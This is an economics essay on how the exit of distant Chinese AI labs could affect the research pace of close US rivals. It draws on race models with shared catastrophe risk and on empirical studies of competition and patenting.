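The leader relaxes in these models because its only rival is far behind. If two leaders are level, neither can relax just because a third firm drops out. If the third firm has already given up, as these models often predict for a distant follower, its formal exit changes nothing. A leader might also slow down for safety. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a shared risk of disaster. In one of its equilibria, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival has caught up.

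### Two level leaders and a follower

An invented three-firm example shows how a follower could still affect the leaders through prices. Two leaders make identical products at a cost of $8 a unit. Each step forward halves a firm's cost, and the follower is k steps behind, so its cost is $16 if k = 1 and $32 if k = 2. Customers spend a fixed total of 1 and buy from the cheapest seller.

Suppose first that the leaders compete on price. As in the two-firm model, they earn nothing while they are level, and a leader that pulls one step ahead earns 0.5. The price is never above $8, and the follower can't sell at that price whether k is 1 or 10, so its exit changes nothing.

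Suppose the leaders avoid undercutting each other while they are level but compete on price once one is ahead. While they are level, they want to charge as much as possible, and only the follower's cost limits their price.

| Follower | Highest price while level | Profit of each level leader | Profit one step ahead | Gain from pulling ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step behind | $16 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
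| Two steps behind | $32 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Three steps behind | $64 | 0.4375 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| None | No limit | Close to 0.5 | 0.5 | Close to 0 |

In general, when the follower is k steps behind, a colluding leader gains 1/2^(k+1) from innovating. As the follower falls back, collusion becomes more profitable and the leaders have less reason to innovate. This is the replacement effect, shared between two firms. With a copying rate of 0.3, the step-by-step formula gives each leader a research intensity of 0.74 if the leaders compete on price. If they collude, it is 0.47 with a follower one step behind, 0.28 with a follower two steps behind and zero with no follower.

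The last row is extreme because customers in the example spend the same total at any price. If they refused to pay more than $32, a follower two or more steps behind would make no difference, since the customers would already limit the price. Most real cases also lie between perfect collusion and unrestrained price competition. If level leaders earned only a fifth of what they could by colluding, the exit of a follower one step behind would reduce the gain from pulling ahead, from 0.45 to 0.40.

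The gain from pulling ahead also leaves out the loss from falling behind. A colluding leader earns nothing if its rival moves first, so the difference between winning and losing is 0.5 in every row. The omission matters little in the step-by-step model, where a firm that falls behind soon gets another chance, but it matters more if the first firm to pull ahead stays ahead for good.

In one example of such a race, the interest rate is 10% and research costs five times the square of a firm's yearly chance of success. Each leader's chance is 0.36 if the leaders compete on price, 0.32 if they collude while a follower is one step behind, and 0.27 if they collude and there is no follower. So the follower's exit slows the colluding leaders by about a sixth but doesn't stop them. Without a follower, however, there is also a second equilibrium in which neither leader does any research. Each is content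 to do none as long as the other does none, but such a truce would be fragile.

A follower's price limit therefore matters only to the extent that the leaders avoid competing with each other on price. Arbel and Tokson report the view that customers treat AI models as interchangeable and switch between them based on cost and convenience. If so, and if the US labs do undercut one another, the price limit set by Chinese labs adds little to the US labs' motive for research.

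### Other ways a follower matters

A follower can also take customers, copy the leaders or overtake them. In each case, the effect of its exit on two neck-and-neck leaders depends on further assumptions.

| What the follower does | Leaders race harder without it if ... | Leaders race less hard without it if ... | Its exit changes nothing if ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells cheap substitutes | its customers move to the leaders | it took customers mainly from a leader that fell behind | its customers use free models or stop buying |
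| Copies the leaders | its copies are better than the runner-up's product | copying kept it close enough to limit colluding leaders' prices | its copies are no better than the runner-up's product and the leaders compete on price |
| Might leap ahead | it could displace a firm that had already won | it could win a lasting prize first | it had already given up |

**Cheap substitutes and the size of the market.** If the follower's cheap product takes a fifth of customer spending and the leaders compete on price for the rest, pulling ahead is worth 0.4 to a leader. If the follower shuts down and its customers move to the leaders, that value rises to 0.5. The leaders still earn nothing when they are level, so the one that pulls ahead gets all of the increase. In the step-by-step formula with a copying rate of 0.3, each leader's research rises by 16%.

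The clearest theoretical reason why removing Chinese labs might make US labs race harder is that the US labs would inherit their market. The strength of this effect depends on how big that market is. Some customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, and might spend much less on American ones. Others run models with freely downloadable weights, which they can keep using after the developer shuts down. The size of the market also matters less when the leaders are further apart. In the two-speed race of Fudenberg and colleagues, a bigger prize makes firms compete harder if they are level or one step apart, but has no effect once the gap is two steps or more.

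Cheap substitutes can also increase the penalty for falling behind. Suppose that some customers always pay for the best model, while the rest want any adequate model at a low price. A leader that slips into second place must share the price-sensitive customers with the follower. If the follower leaves the market, second place becomes more profitable and the leaders have a little less reason to avoid it.

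**Copying and distillation.** In the two-firm model, easier copying makes a lead less valuable. With two leaders and a distant follower, it does so only if the copier gets closer to the winner than the other leader is. In the three-firm example, the winner's cost is $4 and the runner-up's is $8. If a copier's cost falls to $8, the winner can still charge just under $8 and earn 0.5, but if it falls to $4, the winner earns nothing. In Sen and colleagues' model of distillation, the copy never matches the original, so when the leaders are only a small step apart, distillation may harm the winner less than the runner-up does.

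The scale of copying could still be large. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax extracted more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If copying lets the Chinese labs get close to the best US model faster than other US labs can, stopping it would make a lead more valuable, and the US labs would race harder for it.

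Copying affects a single dominant firm differently. Mookherjee and Ray (1991) model such a firm with followers that can only imitate, and ask how the speed of imitation affects the number and timing of its innovations. The answer isn't obvious because copying shortens the time the leader profits from each innovation, but also removes the existing profit that reduces its gain from innovating again. In the three-firm example, a leader that is one step ahead earns 0.5 and would earn 0.75 with a second step, a gain of 0.25. If followers have just copied its first step, it earns nothing, and the next step gains it 0.5. Two level leaders that compete on price have no such profit to begin with, so their incentive to innovate doesn't depend on a follower copying them.

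Leaders also copy followers. Cabral and Polak (2012) point out that Microsoft's Excel owed much to Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet from a rival company. According to Arbel and Tokson, Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's methods after the Chinese lab released its R1 reasoning model. If a follower finds improvements that the leaders then use, its exit could slow progress at the frontier even if the leaders' own effort stayed the same. Labs short of chips have a particular reason to look for more efficient methods, which also help labs with plenty of chips.

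A distant follower may try an approach that the leaders have neglected and overtake them with one discovery. How the leaders respond depends on whether the follower could still do this after one of the leaders has won.

In Grossman and Shapiro's race, p is 0.70 for each leader when both are in the final stage. Adding an outsider with a 10% chance per year of winning the prize before them raises each leader's p to 0.72, because delay becomes more dangerous. If export controls removed the outsider, the leaders would slow down by about 3%. The effect is small because each leader already faces a much greater risk of losing to the other.

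If the outsider also has a 10% chance per year of displacing a leader that has already won, and interest is 10%, the value of the prize halves and each leader's p falls to 0.38. Removing the outsider would raise p back to 0.70. A follower with the same small chance of success can therefore slow the leaders a great deal or speed them up slightly.

The effect is large only when a lead would otherwise be permanent. Suppose instead that a leader typically loses its lead to the other leader within a year, at a rate of 100% per year. Removing a further 10% per year risk of losing it to an outsider then raises the value of a lead by only 9%. Arbel and Tokson describe labs changing places every month, which suggests that leads in AI are even shorter.

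This could change if AI systems began to improve themselves, so that an early lead kept growing. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, the contest would be closer to a patent race with one lasting prize. Removing a follower that could still overtake the winner would then make the leaders race much harder. If nobody could take the prize from a US lab once it had won, removing the follower would slow the leaders slightly.

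## Models of AI races: the number of labs, speed and shared risk

Losing a patent race costs a firm money, but in models of AI races, a lab that moves too fast can also cause a catastrophe that ruins both itself and its rivals. How the number of labs affects their speed therefore depends on who bears the risk of catastrophe as well as on who wins.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that most later ones cite. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. The first success ends the race, so only the winner's precautions matter. Extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if risk-taking affects a team's chances more than skill does. Enmity between teams can also raise the risk, and so, surprisingly, can knowledge of the other teams. The teams choose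 their precautions once and can't respond to each other, so the model is much more about caution than speed.

### One budget, more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its budget between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival.

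If the same total budget is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its money into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A merger has the opposite effect. These results depend on the total being fixed, because a new firm that brought its own chips and money would increase the total as well as split it among more firms.

With few firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so. As the number of firms grows and safety gets a smaller share, that value falls, and it turns negative at a *critical market size*. Firms continue to race beyond that size. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

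In this model, larger budgets for every firm always bring AGI forward. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but they make it more dangerous once the number of firms exceeds the critical market size.

### Three labs, with and without a common rule

In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power, which doesn't change if other labs enter or leave. The model covers a *takeoff period*, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into making AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest.

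Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up research. But computing power has diminishing returns, so a lab needs four times as much to work twice as fast. Danger rises with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. An extra month of delay therefore lets the lab learn more about safety before each new stage, but also exposes it to the present danger for longer.

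In Gan's model, one lab wins a commercial prize at the end of the race. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. In the main example, three racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months. They would take 69 months if they had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

Part of the difference comes from the *hazard externality*. Suppose three labs each have $100 billion at stake, and one of them speeds up, adding a 1% chance of catastrophe. This adds $3 billion to their combined expected loss, but the lab that sped up bears only $1 billion of it and its rivals bear the rest. The rest of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. A head start improves one lab's odds only by worsening the others', so the labs as a group gain nothing from it.

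Gan measures the strength of these forces by a *hurdle*, the smallest reduction in accumulated danger that would make a lab accept another month of delay. Under the common rule, the hurdle is 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. For a racing lab, it is 8.3%, made up of 0.25% for discounting, 0.5% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest.

| What drives the labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
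|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Removing the contest delays arrival by 37 months if the hazard externality remains and by 32 if the externality has already been removed, so the contest accounts for most of the difference in speed either way. The order matters much more for catastrophe risk, where removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if done before removing the externality and 39% if done after.

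Both forces also disappear if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research affects the danger and the arrival date equally for all of them, so the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Very easy copying also discourages research in the step-by-step model. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign labs.

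### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan's calibration is illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the share the other forces don't, so its large role isn't evidence that real labs care mainly about the prize.

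The 69 months are a result of the model, but they describe something close to a pause. The labs put 0.06% of their computing power into research, and they finish only because that computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime. Gan also leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoff, so the labs earn nothing from a better model until the takeoff ends. If the common rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best choice would be 30 months, with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

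The contest also explains less of the gap in risk when racing is assumed to be less dangerous. Its share, averaged over the two orders, falls from 65% to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Below about 12%, fast racing occurs in the model even without a contest, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push research above half of computing power. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though Gan expects a takeoff at full speed to be more dangerous than these general estimates suggest.

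### When fewer labs race harder

In the main version of Gan's model, two labs take 27.7 months, three take 18, and four or five take 14.6. Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to win the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each lab takes into account.

That second effect depends on Gan's unusual assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays constant when the number of labs changes. With four labs, each causes a quarter of the danger, and with three, each causes a third. This isolates the effect on incentives, as Gan intends, but it is a strange description of a real exit, because OpenAI's models wouldn't become more dangerous just because another company had closed.

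Gan also considers the more natural case in which each lab poses the same danger however many others there are. The hurdle is then 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Going from three labs to two still slows the race, but only to about 20 months. Going from four to three makes the remaining labs race slightly harder. When there are many labs, a head start raises any one lab's chance of winning by less. The total danger still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, because each lab adds its own.

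In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found a stronger reversal a year before co-writing the fixed-budget model. In the 2025 model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player, so anyone more careful gives up power without reducing the risk. In equilibrium, all players are therefore equally careless.

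The gain from being slightly less careful than the others is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. A single developer is safer than two competitors, but adding more competitors beyond two reduces recklessness. In Polborn's condition for equilibrium, however, two is the worst number only if a player values winning less than it values avoiding a catastrophe. If it values winning more, three players are more reckless than two.

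The two models with Polborn as an author differ because restrictions cost nothing in the earlier one. Its players have no budget to divide, so adding a player can't shift money from safety to speed. Adding a player only reduces the effect each one can have on who wins.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

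Gan concludes that audits won't slow the race, since each lab gains as much as before from going faster. The audits might lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But safer development weakens the reason to hold back, so the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. By Gan's formula, the takeoff would then take about 16 months instead of 18.

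In that case the labs have no computing power left for customers, which real companies would be very unlikely to accept. The conclusion about speed also follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because a lab's speed depends only on its research share, which the accord doesn't change. In reality, an auditor's objection might delay a training run or release even without a penalty, but the model doesn't include such delays.

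A promise by one lab to go slower would achieve little in Gan's model. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit it would get if the rule bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, since competitors in their model, according to UChicago Harris, respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too.

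### When two firms can hold each other back

Labs in Gan's model choose a research share once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, but if it moves above, a disaster can end both firms' profits. *Pacing* here means advancing no faster than the threshold rises.

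In an invented example of the model, a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by 10% and lowers its rival's by 5%. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Above the threshold, the yearly risk of disaster is constant.

- **Risk below 2.5%: only racing lasts.** If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 5% a year. If both pace, it grows by 2.5%. The extra growth is worth more than the safety.
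- **Risk between 2.5% and 5%: either can last.** Both firms would be better off pacing together. But a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up 5 percentage points of growth to avoid a smaller risk.
- **Risk above 5%: only pacing lasts.** A leader now gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

The middle range exists because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. If it didn't, what was best for one firm would be best for both. Faster safety research lowers both limits and so favours pacing.

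How the leader behaves depends on which equilibrium the firms are in. In the racing equilibrium, the leader races no matter how far behind the follower is. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed, and a leader near the safety threshold slows or pauses until the follower catches up, after which both pace together. A leader somewhat above the threshold may race for a while before it pauses, and one far above it never pauses, because it would have to wait too long for safety research.

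Amodei argued for a long lead over China because the leader could use some of it for safety. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader gives up part of its lead only if the risk is high or it expects the follower to stop racing once the two are level.

Fudenberg and Koh don't model an exit, but their payoffs imply that if the follower in the example stopped for good, the survivor would race at any risk below 5%, including risks at which two firms could have paced together. Its profit would grow by 10% a year at full speed and 5% if it paced. This assumes that progress raises profit by the same percentage with or without a rival, so losing its rival gives a firm no reason to slow down.

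Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, and the rival sees the model only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't undo. In their example, with interest at 12% and a yearly risk of 3%, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 2.3 years. With a risk of 2.6%, the limit falls to about five months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the labs could shorten the delay. Information increases danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it helps here because firms can respond to what they learn.

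*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a model in which high risk does not stop two players from racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets almost everything, but if the deployment goes wrong, both are ruined, whoever was responsible. The loss from a catastrophe is therefore part of the payoff from going first and from going second, and it cancels out when a player compares the two. A worse catastrophe doesn't make either player wait, but it does widen the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss.

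The two models differ on what restraint achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader lowers the danger by slowing down, since nobody else is at the frontier. In Tan's model, a player expects its rival to deploy anyway, so waiting prevents nothing. A level rival can deploy soon enough to make a leader's restraint useless, which a distant follower can't. By Tan's reasoning, two close US labs would therefore have the same motive to rush whether or not a Chinese lab was far behind them.

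### Competition without a prize for coming first

In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) model investment in AI and renewable energy. The developers in their model earn money by selling AI, and the model includes no bonus for being first and no shared catastrophe. In one version, two developers choose how capable to make their AI and then set prices.

Competition lowers the return to capability because developers share the market and because added capability brings in less extra revenue when a rival is improving too. Each developer therefore gives more weight to energy costs, and renewable capacity has more influence on how far it expands. Gui and Dai conclude that a dominant developer has a stronger incentive to expand its computing power than one facing competition.

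This restraint works only in markets of moderate size. In one numerical case, both developers push to the frontier once the market's potential exceeds $170.5 billion, a size Gui and Dai consider plausible because US investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025. The developers in their model choose a level of capability within a single period, so it can show how far they push capability but doesn't measure their speed.

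Their result differs from Gan's mainly because a small lead is rewarded differently in the two models. If a lead wins a prize, a lab speeds up when a rival is level with it. If labs earn only from ordinary sales, a rival mostly takes away revenue that would have paid for more capability. Frontier labs have customers and also hope for a lasting lead, so theory can't settle which effect is stronger.

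### The exit of a rival that is already behind

Removing a lab also means different things in these models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the industry's total budget is fixed, so the lab's share passes to the survivors. In Gan's model the lab's computing power disappears with it, and in Gui and Dai's the survivor gets the whole market. In most of the comparisons, the missing lab was as advanced as the rest, so the conclusion that fewer labs make for a slower race can't simply be applied to Chinese labs that are far behind. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a follower but only one leader, so it can't show how two equally advanced leaders would treat each other after the follower left.

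Gan's contest suits this question best because a late lab still has some chance of winning the prize. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but the hurdles below follow from the formulas if each lab's own danger is fixed and the prize is worth three times a lab's other business, as in Gan's main example. A higher hurdle means the leaders race harder.

| Position of the extra lab | Hurdle with two level leaders | Hurdle with three level leaders |
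|---|---|---|
| Level with the leaders | 8.25% | 7.99% |
| Six months behind | 8.19% | 8.13% |
| One year behind | 8.05% | 8.20% |
| Two years behind | 7.79% | 8.24% |
| Gone | 7.50% | 8.25% |

If a lab six months behind the leaders exits, the takeoff lengthens by roughly two months when there are two leaders but shortens by less than two weeks when there are three. The exit improves each leader's odds of winning, which makes a head start more valuable but also gives the leader more to lose in a catastrophe. With two leaders, the added caution outweighs the added incentive to speed up, while with three the two effects nearly cancel.

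The follower's exit could have a larger effect by increasing the size of the prize. If the three leaders took over the follower's market and the prize grew by a fifth, the hurdle would rise from 8.25% to about 8.9%, and the takeoff would shrink from 18 months to about 16. As in the step-by-step model, the leaders' strongest reason to race harder is the chance of gaining the follower's customers.

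If manufacturers can't meet total demand, US labs might also get some of the chips that would otherwise have gone to China.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of such a transfer depends on whether the Chinese labs could have won the race. If they could have, the transfer divides the same resources among fewer contenders, which slows the race. If they were too far behind, the number of contenders stays the same and each has more to spend, so AGI arrives earlier. Tighter controls on labs that are already far behind could therefore speed up frontier development even if the US leaders' motives didn't change.

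By a rough estimate from Gan's formula, the takeoff would take 17 months instead of 18 if each US lab had 20% more computing power and still put half of it into research. With 50% more, it would take just under 16. Under the January 2026 cap on H200 exports, redirecting China's share evenly among US customers would raise the US supply of that chip by 50% at most. A lab's total computing power would rise by less, since labs also use other chips.

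## Evidence across industries: patents, new entrants and Chinese imports

In theory, close leaders could respond in almost any way when a distant rival drops out, so data would help. Economists have compared innovation across hundreds of firms, most of them manufacturers. The best-known studies measure how innovation changed when firms competed harder on price, when foreign companies set up new sites in Britain, and when Chinese manufacturers took customers from European and American ones. These studies don't cover what happens when a rival exits.

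### Patents and profit margins in Britain

Aghion and colleagues found the inverted-U in data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They took every listed company whose name began with A to L, added all those with large research budgets, and dropped companies with missing data or big mergers. They then sorted the companies into 17 broad industries and averaged the data by industry and year, which gave 354 observations.

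They measured innovation by the number of patents per company at the US patent office. Some patents are worth far more than others, so they weighted each one by how often later patents cited it.

Aghion and colleagues measured competition using the *Lerner index*, the share of the price that a firm keeps after covering its costs. In company accounts, this is operating profit minus the cost of capital, divided by sales. Their measure of competition is one minus the industry's average Lerner index, so it is 0.95 if firms keep $5 of every $100 in sales, and 1 if price only just covers cost. They preferred this to market shares because many British companies sold abroad, so a company's share of the British market was a poor measure of the competition it faced.

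The measure ranged from 0.87, in office and computing machinery in 1973, to 0.99. The curve that they fitted allows for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. It peaks at 0.947, close to the median of 0.95, so the data cover both the rising and the falling side. The fitted equation implies the following:

| Competition | Average profit margin | Patents, compared with the peak |
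|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 13% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 64% |
| 0.947 | 5.3% | 100% |
| 0.97 | 3% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69% |

This curve is much steeper than the one in the worked example of the step-by-step model, where innovation varied by less than 3% over the whole range of price competition. But few industries are at the extremes. An industry one standard deviation to either side of the peak has about 10% fewer patents than one at the peak.

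The curve could be misleading if innovation also affects competition. A company with a successful invention can charge more, which may make its industry look less competitive. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked for changes in competition that had little to do with inventions. They used the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European Union's Single Market Programme, and cases in which Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission imposed changes on an industry. These policies reached different industries at different times, such as brewing in 1986, steel in 1987, and razors and blades in 1990.

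Economists call such outside causes *instruments*. Aghion and colleagues predicted competition in each industry from the policies and data on the same industries in the US and France. They then added the part they couldn't predict to the regression as a control. The curve hardly changed, and its peak moved from 0.947 to 0.940.

They also tested whether it matters how close an industry's firms are in technology. They measured the technology gap as the average shortfall between firms' productivity and that of the industry's best firm. As the model predicts, industries with a gap below the median had more patents at every level of competition, and their curve was steeper. Tougher competition was also associated with a slightly wider gap. An increase of one standard deviation in competition went with a gap about 0.02 wider, compared with an average gap of 0.49.

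The median gap was 0.51, so an industry could count as one of the more level ones even if its average firm was only half as productive as its best. The leading US AI firms are probably much closer to each other than that.

### Does the curve hold up?

The original study of the British data fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere if it flattens at all, even if innovation really just levels off. In *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the data using a curve that could level off without falling, and still found a probability of over 99% that patenting rises and then falls as competition increases. But this result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman also remained unsure whether profit margins and patents are good measures of competition and innovation.

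Correa (2011), in *Innovation & Competition in a Memory Process*, raised a more damaging objection. In October 1982 the US created a new appeals court for patent cases, and some scholars think this made patents easier to get and lowered their quality. Aghion and colleagues counted US patents, so their measure could have changed even if innovation didn't. Correa split the data at the end of 1982 and found no significant relationship between competition and patents in the later period. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, a later version of this work found a positive relationship before the break. Correa also argued that the policy changes were not independent of innovation, so they can't be used to separate cause from effect. However, splitting the 354 observations makes a real effect harder to detect.

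Correa's own theory is that innovation has a "memory", meaning that a firm that has just succeeded is more likely to succeed again. This gives a follower a strong reason to catch up even when competition is tough. In Correa's model, this incentive keeps firms level most of the time, and more competition always means more innovation. AI development may have a memory of this kind if a better model helps a lab build the next one. But a leading lab would benefit from that too, whereas the leader in Correa's model has no reason to innovate.

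The American evidence is mixed. In *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, Hashmi (2013) found that patenting among listed US manufacturers fell mildly as competition increased. Hashmi used exchange rates, which affect how much foreign competition an industry faces, as an instrument for competition. Hashmi's explanation was that British firms were technologically closer to their rivals than American firms were, so they had more to gain from escaping competition.

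However, a 2011 draft of the same paper found the opposite, that more competition went with more patents. The draft used other measures of foreign competition as instruments and covered 7,789 firms in 116 industries from 1976 to 2001, with 2,756 observations. Hashmi explained the result by assuming that American firms were closer to each other in technology, though the average technology gap in the draft was 0.49 in both countries. Since both the result and its explanation changed direction between versions, neither version is strong evidence about how closeness changes the curve.

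Correa also studied 220 American industries from 1991 to 2003 with Carmine Ornaghi. In industries where current innovation depended on past innovation, innovation rose with competition. In the other industries, more competition reduced innovation once competition was already intense. The published study, Correa and Ornaghi (2014), *Competition & Innovation*, covered more than two decades and found faster technological progress in more competitive US industries, measured by either patents or productivity growth.

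Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 study, and Van Reenen list further studies that support the inverted-U, from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and others that question it, from Sweden and Japan. They think the inverted-U has "held up reasonably well" but that competition raises innovation more often than it lowers it. The second claim seems safer than the first, given the doubts about the falling side of the curve.

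Two other approaches don't rely on profit margins. *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation* compares patenting in 68 countries from 1991 to 2015, using over 1.4 million firm-year observations. Firms in countries with stricter competition laws produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. But Griffith and Van Reenen describe a 2020 study by Kang of every cartel that US authorities prosecuted, which found that firms innovated more while their cartel operated than after the authorities broke it up. Kang attributed this to the extra money cartels gave firms for research.

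The results also depend on whether industries or firms are being compared. In the 1990s, Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen studied British companies using a list of over 4,000 important innovations compiled by experts. Industries that became less concentrated or more open to imports went on to innovate more. Within an industry, however, the companies with the largest market shares innovated most. So the fact that the biggest AI labs produce most of the advances doesn't show that a more concentrated industry would produce more.

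### When a foreign rival arrives

Changes in competition from outside rivals resemble the case of the Chinese labs more closely than changes in profit margins do. In *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007; final version 2009) studied how British firms responded when foreign companies set up new sites in their industry. The final version uses data from 1987 to 1993. They chose foreign companies because these were likely to bring advanced technology, and measured how far each British industry lagged by comparing its output per worker with that of its US counterpart.

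In British industries close to the American level, more foreign entry led to faster productivity growth and more patents by existing firms. In industries far behind, the effect was weak or negative. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues argue that a firm near the frontier can survive against an advanced newcomer by innovating, so the threat of entry leads it to innovate more. A firm far behind would probably lose anyway, which makes research a poor investment.

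Foreign companies may choose to enter industries where local firms are about to do badly. To deal with this, Aghion, Blundell and colleagues again used privatisations, merger cases and the Single Market Programme as instruments. Productivity might also rise simply because local firms copy the newcomers. The researchers therefore looked at patents, since a firm can't normally patent something it has copied, and found the same pattern.

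The US AI leaders resemble the British firms near the frontier. On this evidence, a new rival with equally advanced technology would make them innovate more, and losing such a rival would probably make them innovate less. A Chinese lab well behind the frontier is a different kind of threat. Export controls that turned a close Chinese rival into a distant one would therefore remove an incentive for the US leaders to innovate, but if the lab was already far behind, the study gives no reason to expect much change.

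The finding about firms that are far behind applies more naturally to the Chinese labs. A wider gap with US labs would discourage them from spending on research to win those labs' customers, unless their government or their home market gave them other reasons to continue.

### Chinese imports in Europe and the US

After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, its exports to rich countries grew enormously. Many Western manufacturers faced a sudden increase in competition that they had not caused, which makes this period useful for studying how competition affects innovation.

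Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect of Chinese import competition in 12 European countries. According to Hashmi's draft, an early version covered half a million firms from 1996 to 2007. Firms that faced more Chinese competition cut jobs, but also took out more patents, adopted more information technology and became more productive. The job losses were much larger in low-technology firms, so employment also shifted towards the more innovative ones. Part of the evidence comes from the end of the Multi-Fibre Agreement's quotas on textile and clothing imports. China gained access to the deal that abolished these quotas when it joined the World Trade Organization.

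For the US, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, found the opposite. They matched three decades of patents to the companies that owned them. Companies facing more Chinese imports had lower sales and profits, spent less on research and produced fewer patents. These declines were larger for companies that had been less profitable or used less capital. In a 2016 draft, Autor and colleagues described companies' main response as scaling back their operations worldwide.

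The difference doesn't seem to come from the statistical method. Autor and colleagues isolated the effect of China's growth by using its exports to other rich countries as an instrument. Griffith and Van Reenen report that Bloom, Romer, Terry and Van Reenen tried the same approach on the European data in 2021 and still found a positive effect.

Both teams suggest the inverted-U as an explanation. European markets were more regulated and still partly separate from each other in the 1990s, so European firms faced less competition than American firms did. More competition then moved European firms up the rising side of the curve and American firms down the falling side.

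This is plausible but hard to confirm. In Hashmi's draft, the average profit margin was 24% in the US data and 5% in the British data, which would mean the American industries had less competition. The two datasets may deduct different costs, and Britain isn't typical of Europe. Still, if we can't tell from profit margins which country had more competition, we also can't tell whether the two were on opposite sides of the curve.

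Another explanation is that industry averages hide differences between firms. *Escaping Product Market Rivalry Through Innovation* examines 668 US firms in electronics and electrical appliances. It compares the product descriptions in their annual reports with customs descriptions of goods from Chinese firms that began exporting to the US between 2001 and 2003. The more similar the descriptions, the more directly the US firm competed with the new exporters.

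Patenting fell more in industries where China's new trade status made a bigger difference, which agrees with Autor and colleagues. Within industries, however, firms that competed more directly with the newcomers patented more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of similarity raised patenting by roughly 10%. These firms also moved into technologies and lines of business that were new to them, which suggests they were trying to avoid Chinese competition as well as beat it.

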